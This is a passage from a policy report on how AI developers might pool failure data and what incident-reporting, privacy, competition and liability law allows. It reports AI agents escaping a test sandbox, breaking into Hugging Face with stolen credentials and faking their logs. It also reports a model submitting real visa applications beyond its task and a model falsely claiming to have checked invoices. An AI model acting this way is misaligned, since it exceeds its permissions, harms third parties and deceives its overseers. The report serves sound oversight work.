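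CISA would be a natural host for the sharing centre, but its position is uncertain. The nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation wants CISA to lead on security for the AI industry because it already works across many sectors. A former homeland security official predicted a turf war over that role (Johnson 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). By November the White House had a new AI task force and had left CISA out of public discussions about it (Geller 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*). CISA's experience with Automated Indicator Sharing is another reason for caution. IT-ISAC argues for using existing sharing centres (*Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*).

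**Government institutes** are more independent of the companies. The main American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. Meserole testified that many leading developers already have voluntary channels with the US government, including the center, and he would rather strengthen these than build new institutions. His own organisation runs one of the existing channels, so he has an interest in the outcome, but he is probably right that trust takes years to build.

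The center may have too few resources. 李 reports in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* that some people planning the standards body doubt the center can keep up with the testing that advanced models need. Companies also want to know when the public could demand information that they had volunteered to an agency. Many users would be alarmed if a government department could query every AI company's logs, even if it received only counts.

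On October 28, 2026, Singapore's Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents at an online meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) reports that interested countries would agree on incident categories and what information to share, then test ways to exchange it securely. Wong compared the idea to aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as crashes.

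He also pointed out that most knowledge about advanced models' safety comes from their developers, while businesses and governments see serious failures too. Reports from these users would fill a gap in providers' records. But the proposal covers only incidents and near misses, so calculating failure rates would require separate data on how much the models are used. Its shared categories could be a useful start.

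No candidate has all four qualities, so dividing the work might be best. The Forum could extend its agreement to failure counts, since it already has the members and the contracts. An independent nonprofit could hold the counts, as MITRE does with airline data. A government institute could receive the totals and have the power to demand an explanation when something looks wrong. This arrangement would take longer to negotiate than one with a single operator, but it would keep companies from controlling the evidence without requiring the government to hold the data.

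### Objections to a central operator

Critics of such a system could reasonably fear surveillance. Weekly totals of false claims reveal almost nothing about any user, but an operator that can send new questions to every company could learn much more than it stores. It could ask how many users discussed a protest, then ask for the count in each city. Differential privacy would hide individuals but not a city's total. The operator should therefore have a short public list of permitted questions, and every company should be able to refuse any question that isn't on it.

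A central collection also attracts thieves, and the danger depends mostly on what it contains. Stolen failure rates would embarrass companies and help their competitors, but working jailbreaks could help a thief attack several companies' models at once. The Forum's members already exchange collections of such jailbreaks. An operator should store jailbreaks separately from the counts and delete each one once the affected companies have fixed the weakness.

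Reciprocity, which gives warnings only to companies that contribute data, solves free riding but could hurt small firms. If contributing costs $3 million regardless of a company's size, a startup can't afford it and won't get the warnings. An operator could instead give urgent warnings to everyone and reserve detailed comparisons for contributors. It could also base fees on revenue and lend small firms a ready-made judge model.

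Developers of open-weight models often have no data to contribute. The plans for the standards body leave Meta and many open-source developers out of the first round of assessments, 李 reports, and some people in the industry fear that it will become a barrier to competitors. There is also a strong safety case for including these developers. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) calls for independent incident reporting on open models and agents. It cites a demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers used AI models running on local machines to power a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread. A pool limited to the largest companies would be unlikely to detect such a worm until it reached one of their customers.

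The most serious objection is probably that industry would control the evidence. Companies that fund an operator can influence its definitions and decide what it publishes. The Forum's full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell how it deals with a member that withholds information. According to 李, one person who had worked with the Forum doubted that new bodies of this kind solve much, and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create them in response to public worry.

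ASIAS has a milder form of the same problem, because its data are confidential and outsiders can't check what the analysts missed. The operator of an AI pool could give companies a minority of its board seats and keep the right to publish industry totals without their approval. Researchers could submit questions, as they did in Anthropic's 2026 pilot, and an auditor could check the reported counts. Companies would be less willing to join on these terms, but if they could veto every unflattering number, the public would have little more reason to trust the pool than to trust the companies' own reports.

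## What the law requires companies to report and what it stops them sharing

AI developers have to report some failures to governments, but usually only the most serious ones, and other developers don't automatically receive the reports. A company that wants to share more has to comply with privacy law, competition law and its contracts with customers. A court or regulator may also demand to see whatever the company writes down.

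### Who has to report, and when

These are the main rules for the largest developers:

| | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones | A serious incident | "Without undue delay"; a code of practice adds fixed deadlines | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
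| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | The state's emergency office, which may pass it to other officials |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | The same developers | The same kinds of incident | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe one has happened | An office in the state's financial regulator, which may pass it to other agencies |
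| US federal arrangements | Developers of advanced AI | Break-ins, jailbreaks and control incidents | "Immediately", according to the White House task force | Federal agencies |

The EU rule also requires providers to document incidents and report possible fixes, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The European Commission says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Companies that sign the voluntary code of practice also commit to monitoring their models after release. The code's reporting deadlines include five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

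The AI Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, come closer to requiring telemetry. Providers must collect and analyse data on how a system performs throughout its life. They must also report serious incidents to national authorities, and A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* describes the Commission's draft guidance on how to do so. A general chatbot doesn't usually count as high-risk.

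California and New York define a critical safety incident in the same way. The texts in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) and New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) list four kinds:

- Someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm. The risk must be of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
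- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count in an evaluation designed to elicit such deception.

Only the last kind requires no actual harm. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Both exempt the reports from public records requests. Members of the public can also report incidents. In California, they use a confidential portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, but the act doesn't let private individuals sue, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York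 Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The federal arrangements are broader and vaguer. Hoefer writes that in October 2026 the White House's AI task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put a senior defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the process. It is unclear how the government would punish a company that failed to report an incident, because the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. Three agencies published voluntary guidance on control incidents that month. It covers incidents that affect nobody outside the developer, but excludes actions that an attacker caused, for example with a prompt injection.

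Hoefer's main example shows how much the definitions matter. Anthropic told a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. This looks like a control incident under the federal guidance, but it probably wouldn't count as a critical safety incident in California because nobody was hurt.

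### The Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face was a much more serious test of the rules. OpenAI's models escaped from the hacking test described earlier and broke into Hugging Face, partly with stolen credentials, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 automated actions. It stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests.

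About 1,200 agents found the message board the models used to coordinate, and 700 joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The agents also faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI reported that the agents accessed four accounts on four outside services, using one to relay traffic and another to store data (Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*).

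In August an official from California's emergency office told state legislators that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. KQED attributed this to an exception for the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the statute's exception is narrower. It covers evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking. The faked logs might therefore have counted as deception under the fourth category. It is less clear whether they showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk", which the definitions don't explain. California's reading is defensible, but a threshold that leaves out hundreds of AI agents attacking another company is too high if the state wants to learn from failures.

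OpenAI notified EU authorities, though it may not have had to. Küsters points out in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the AI Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market. OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was an internal one it had never released. But its account also named GPT-5.6 Sol, which it did not describe as pre-release, so the exemption might not cover the whole incident. OpenAI later filed a separate EU report about the German wiki its agents had taken over. The Commission confirmed that report but wouldn't say when it arrived, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI met the "undue delay" standard.

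The state deadlines also depend on when a company discovers an incident. If the breach had been reportable in California and OpenAI had discovered it through the July 19 alert, the deadline would have been August 3. If the activity an internal team saw in late May had counted as discovery, the deadline would have passed by mid-June, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. New York's 72 hours can start as soon as a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which makes it harder to wait for a full investigation before reporting. But a company that never searches its logs may never trigger either state's deadline.

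### What GovAI would change

GovAI criticises both regimes for letting others learn so little from the breach. California didn't require a report. The EU received one, but its rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share lessons with one another. METR and Redwood Research could investigate only because OpenAI let them. Mission Local reports that their investigation covered an 18-day period and that they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI responded.

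GovAI also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It recommends more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something, which would have helped Hugging Face. Developers would have to preserve certain data, plan how to fix failures, and show that they had made the changes. Governments would test "safe harbours" to encourage early, candid reports, similar to the protections for pilots who report mistakes.

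The preservation rule would be valuable because the agents used the German wiki for about two months, and many companies delete logs after 30 days. But a general rule would conflict with zero data retention and with privacy laws that limit storage. Regulators could avoid most of the conflict by requiring long retention only for logs from training, testing and internal use. The summer's incidents happened in those settings, and the logs from them contain far less customer data.

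Even with all these changes, regulators would collect incident reports, not failure rates. California's form covers the date of the incident, a short description, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved internal use, but not how many tasks the model performed. From 2027 the state must produce a yearly report combining the incidents it has reviewed. New York must do the same from 2028, under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026).

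The first report may be nearly empty. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Adding up reports from different governments would not help much, since *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no agreed definition of an AI "incident" as of July 2025. Legislators could fix part of this with little effort by requiring each developer to state how many tasks its models performed in the reporting period and how many of those tasks it checked.

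### When a total counts as anonymous

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a company needs a legal basis for everything it does with personal data. It may reuse the data only for purposes compatible with the one it collected the data for. Information about health, politics, religion or sex life gets extra protection, so a company needs a stronger justification to run a judge model that looks for suicidal thoughts than one that looks for false claims that work is finished. The second model will also process some conversations that contain sensitive details.

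The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data, so a pool would be much simpler if its counts qualified. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, adopted draft guidance on this question, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*. The public could comment until October 30, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), so the final version may differ. Data are safely anonymous if they pass three tests, which Anthropic also applies to the usage data it publishes:

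- **No record isolation:** the data contain no combination of details that is unique to one person.
- **No linkage:** nobody can match the data to information about the same person held elsewhere.
- **No inference:** nobody can use the data to reach a specific, meaningful conclusion about an individual.

Data that fail a test may still be anonymous, but they need closer analysis. The chance of identifying someone must be insignificant, though it need not be zero.

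Totals can also reveal information about one person. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company announces that its engineers earn €550,000 between them. An internal report shows that five of the six engineers form a team that costs €480,000. Anyone with both documents can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. A pool that published exact counts for all products and for all but one product could expose a single user's case in the same way. Adding noise with a typical error of 2 to the counts would make the subtraction unreliable.

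The EDPB suggests checking whether a conclusion about someone depends on their data by removing their records, producing the results again, and seeing whether the conclusion still follows. Differential privacy limits how much removing one person's records can change the results. A noisy count with a small ε should therefore do well on this test, although its designers would still need to document why.

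The same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. For example, a hospital may be able to identify patients from records that an independent research institute can't link to anyone. But if the institute works on the hospital's instructions, the records are personal data for both, because the legal test is whether the hospital can identify the patients. The same distinction would apply to the operator of a pool of AI data. If it only carries out the companies' instructions, it can't treat their data as anonymous just because its own staff can't identify anyone.

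A contract that forbids members from identifying users is not enough by itself, because the EDPB doesn't treat a contractual ban like a legal one. A company may also have to tell users who will receive their data, even if the recipient can't identify them. The EU's top court ruled this way in a 2025 case about a banking authority, because the data were personal when the authority collected them.

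Anonymizing personal data counts as using it. The EDPB presumes that the original legal basis covers anonymization if it is part of the same activity and has the same purpose. A company that already checks conversations for safety could therefore produce a count as part of that work, explain the sharing in its privacy notice, and share only the total with noise added. A company that collected conversations only to answer users would have more to justify.

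### American privacy law and customer contracts

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits when companies that carry or store messages for the public may disclose the contents. How far the law applies to chatbots is unsettled, but a cautious provider would assume that it covers them. The law allows disclosure with a user's consent, or when a provider must disclose the contents to protect its own rights or property. The second exception might cover a warning about an attack on the provider, but it is a weaker basis for disclosures meant to help a rival.

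Related wiretapping law defines a message's contents to include any information about its "substance, purport, or meaning". That definition could cover fingerprints like BinaryShield's, which work because they capture a message's meaning. Sharing a count that identifies no user or message carries much less legal risk.

The main health privacy law, HIPAA, covers hospitals, insurers and the companies that handle patient records for them. If a hospital uses an AI model to summarise records, the model's provider may use those records only as its agreement with the hospital allows. HIPAA usually doesn't protect what a person tells a chatbot at home about an illness. The law permits the sharing of de-identified records, once 18 kinds of identifier have been removed or an expert has found the risk of identification very small. Providers need the hospital's permission to de-identify the data. Removing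 identifiers automatically from long conversations is also error-prone, so providers should share counts from hospitals rather than the text.

Contracts can block sharing even when the law permits it. A bank may have agreed to automated checks of its traffic for misuse, but not to having a new judge model count mistakes in that traffic for a pool. Providers could add a standard clause that lets them collect and share specific safety counts but not share any text. A customer that rejected the clause could still run the judge itself and contribute its own count. The pool should record which customers' traffic is missing, because a change in contracts could otherwise be mistaken for a change in the failure rate.

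### Trade secrets and competition law

A company can lose trade-secret protection for information if it doesn't take reasonable steps to keep it secret. It can usually share secrets under a confidentiality agreement, but a rival's engineers can't forget what they have read. Under SB 53, a developer may black out trade secrets in the documents it publishes, but it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. A pool could use the same rule, so that an auditor could later check whether a company had hidden a failure by calling it a trade secret.

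Competition law matters because the members of the pool would be rivals. American and European law both allow competitors to exchange some information, but not in ways that reduce competition, for example by helping them coordinate prices. Sharing the number of false claims a model makes is fairly harmless. To calculate a rate, the pool also needs the number of tasks the model performed, which is more sensitive because weekly traffic shows how fast a company is growing and which products are selling.

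An independent operator could receive both figures and publish only the rate. Until 2023, US antitrust agencies had a safe harbour for surveys of prices and wages in health care, which other industries also used as a guide. A third party had to run the survey, and the data had to be at least three months old. Each published figure had to combine data from at least five organisations, with none supplying more than 25%. An AI pool might struggle to meet these conditions because there are few leading developers, and one of them could easily account for more than a quarter of the traffic. A three-month delay would be fine for comparing models but too long for raising an alarm. Because the safe harbour no longer exists, even a pool that met its conditions would need its own legal advice.

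Companies that share information should still each decide alone whether to withdraw a model or ban a customer. If five providers agreed to ban everyone on a shared list, a banned customer could call the agreement a boycott. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement probably carries less of this risk because it covers only threats to national security and public safety, as Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) notes.

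### Records that a court can demand

Hoefer observes that a candid incident report is valuable evidence of what a company knew and when. The states' exemptions from public records requests don't prevent its use in a lawsuit, because a plaintiff can ask a court for the company's own copy.

The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI shows how broad such demands can be. In May 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had deleted. The order was in force for about four months and didn't cover customers with zero data retention. The court later made OpenAI hand over 20 million conversations with users' names removed. Users who had nothing to do with the dispute had their conversations kept for a purpose they could hardly have expected.

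Regulators can also demand records. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, October 2026) reports on a consumer protection inquiry by the US Federal Trade Commission. If a pool had held both companies' failure records, the agency would have had an obvious reason to seek them there.

An operator can most reliably avoid having to hand over companies' data by holding little of it, for example by deleting each company's figures after publishing the total. However, it must stop deleting relevant records once it expects a lawsuit. Companies can also have lawyers direct an investigation, which protects legal advice but not the underlying facts.

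Congress could go further by copying a 2005 law on medical errors. Under that law, hospitals can send reports of errors to patient safety organisations, and patients who sue generally can't obtain those reports, though they can still obtain their medical records. An AI version could protect what companies write for the pool but keep the original logs available to people who were harmed, so that companies couldn't hide evidence by sharing it.

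### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

Congress has already removed many of these barriers for sharing information about cyberattacks. The 2015 Act, which also underlies Automated Indicator Sharing, lets companies exchange "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures despite other American laws. Companies that follow its rules are protected from lawsuits over the sharing, and the exchange doesn't violate federal antitrust law. Indicators sent to the government are exempt from public records requests. In return, companies must remove personal information they know is not directly related to the threat. The Act doesn't override the GDPR.

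Its biggest weakness is that it keeps expiring, first at the end of September 2025. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) counts two lapses, while Matishak (2026), in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, writes of "a handful". The latest extension lasts until December 11, 2026, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*. On December 8 the House introduced a spending bill that would extend it again.

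Business groups want Congress to renew the Act for ten years through the annual defence bill (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Banks and utilities are among the industries asking for protection until 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, insists that a long renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*). He will lose the chair when Democrats take control of the Senate in January, which may make renewal easier. AI companies that rely on the Act should agree now on what they will stop sharing if it lapses.

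It is also unclear how much AI misbehaviour the Act covers. It defines a cybersecurity threat as, roughly, an action on or through a computer system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security of a system or its data. The definition doesn't require a human attacker, so the addresses and methods OpenAI's agents used against Hugging Face should qualify. An escape from a company's own test environment probably qualifies too, although a lawyer could dispute what the company had authorised.

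Other failures don't fit the Act well. The model that sent visa applications used a public form in the ordinary way, and a model that skips 11 invoices and says it checked them hasn't attacked anything. A jailbreak that makes an agent send out a customer's files is a cyber threat, but one that gets advice on making a biological weapon may not be, because the filter it defeats doesn't protect a computer system. A failure rate probably falls outside the Act even if every failure was a break-in, since a rate doesn't help anyone identify a particular threat. Congress could close much of this gap by adding control incidents, as the October guidance defines them, to what companies may share.

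### Three exchanges under these rules

Suppose five AI companies want to exchange a noisy count of false claims of finished work, a fingerprint of a prompt that tricks agents into transferring money, and the full transcript of an agent's break-in. The table gives a rough assessment, which could change with the details:

| | Noisy count | Prompt fingerprint | Full transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Probably anonymous | Often personal data | Personal data if it contains anything about a user |
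| Stored Communications Act | Little risk | Possibly counts as contents | Contents, if it comes from a customer |
| Customer contracts | A clause allowing counts | A clause allowing fingerprints | The customer's specific consent |
| Competition law | Little risk if the operator hides traffic figures | Little risk if each company acts alone | Could reveal unreleased products |
| Lawsuits | Weak evidence about any one case | Shows when the company knew of the attack | Strong evidence |
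| 2015 Act | Probably doesn't apply | Probably applies | Applies to the parts that describe the attack |

The count could go ahead first, using the procedure described earlier for five companies. Most of the remaining work is on contracts, because some business customers will not have agreed to the use of the judge.

The fingerprint is designed to find the same text elsewhere, which is close to what the EDPB's linkage test is meant to rule out. If a prompt names John Smith and his bank, a company that already holds a copy can match the fingerprint to it. Removing names first helps, but BinaryShield's random flips don't stop someone from guessing a prompt and checking whether its fingerprint matches. The companies should treat such fingerprints as personal data and share only those from confirmed attacks. The 2015 Act would then protect the companies in the United States, and in Europe they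 could argue that preventing fraud is a legitimate interest that outweighs the small intrusion on users.

Whether to share the transcript depends more on its source than on its length. If the agent was working for a bank, the transcript could contain customers' data and the bank's secrets, so the provider should usually write an incident report and share that instead. If the break-in happened in an internal test, as it did at OpenAI, there may be no customer whose consent the company needs. The company would still have to remove stolen credentials and anything private that the agent took from its victim, and tell the victim before telling its rivals.
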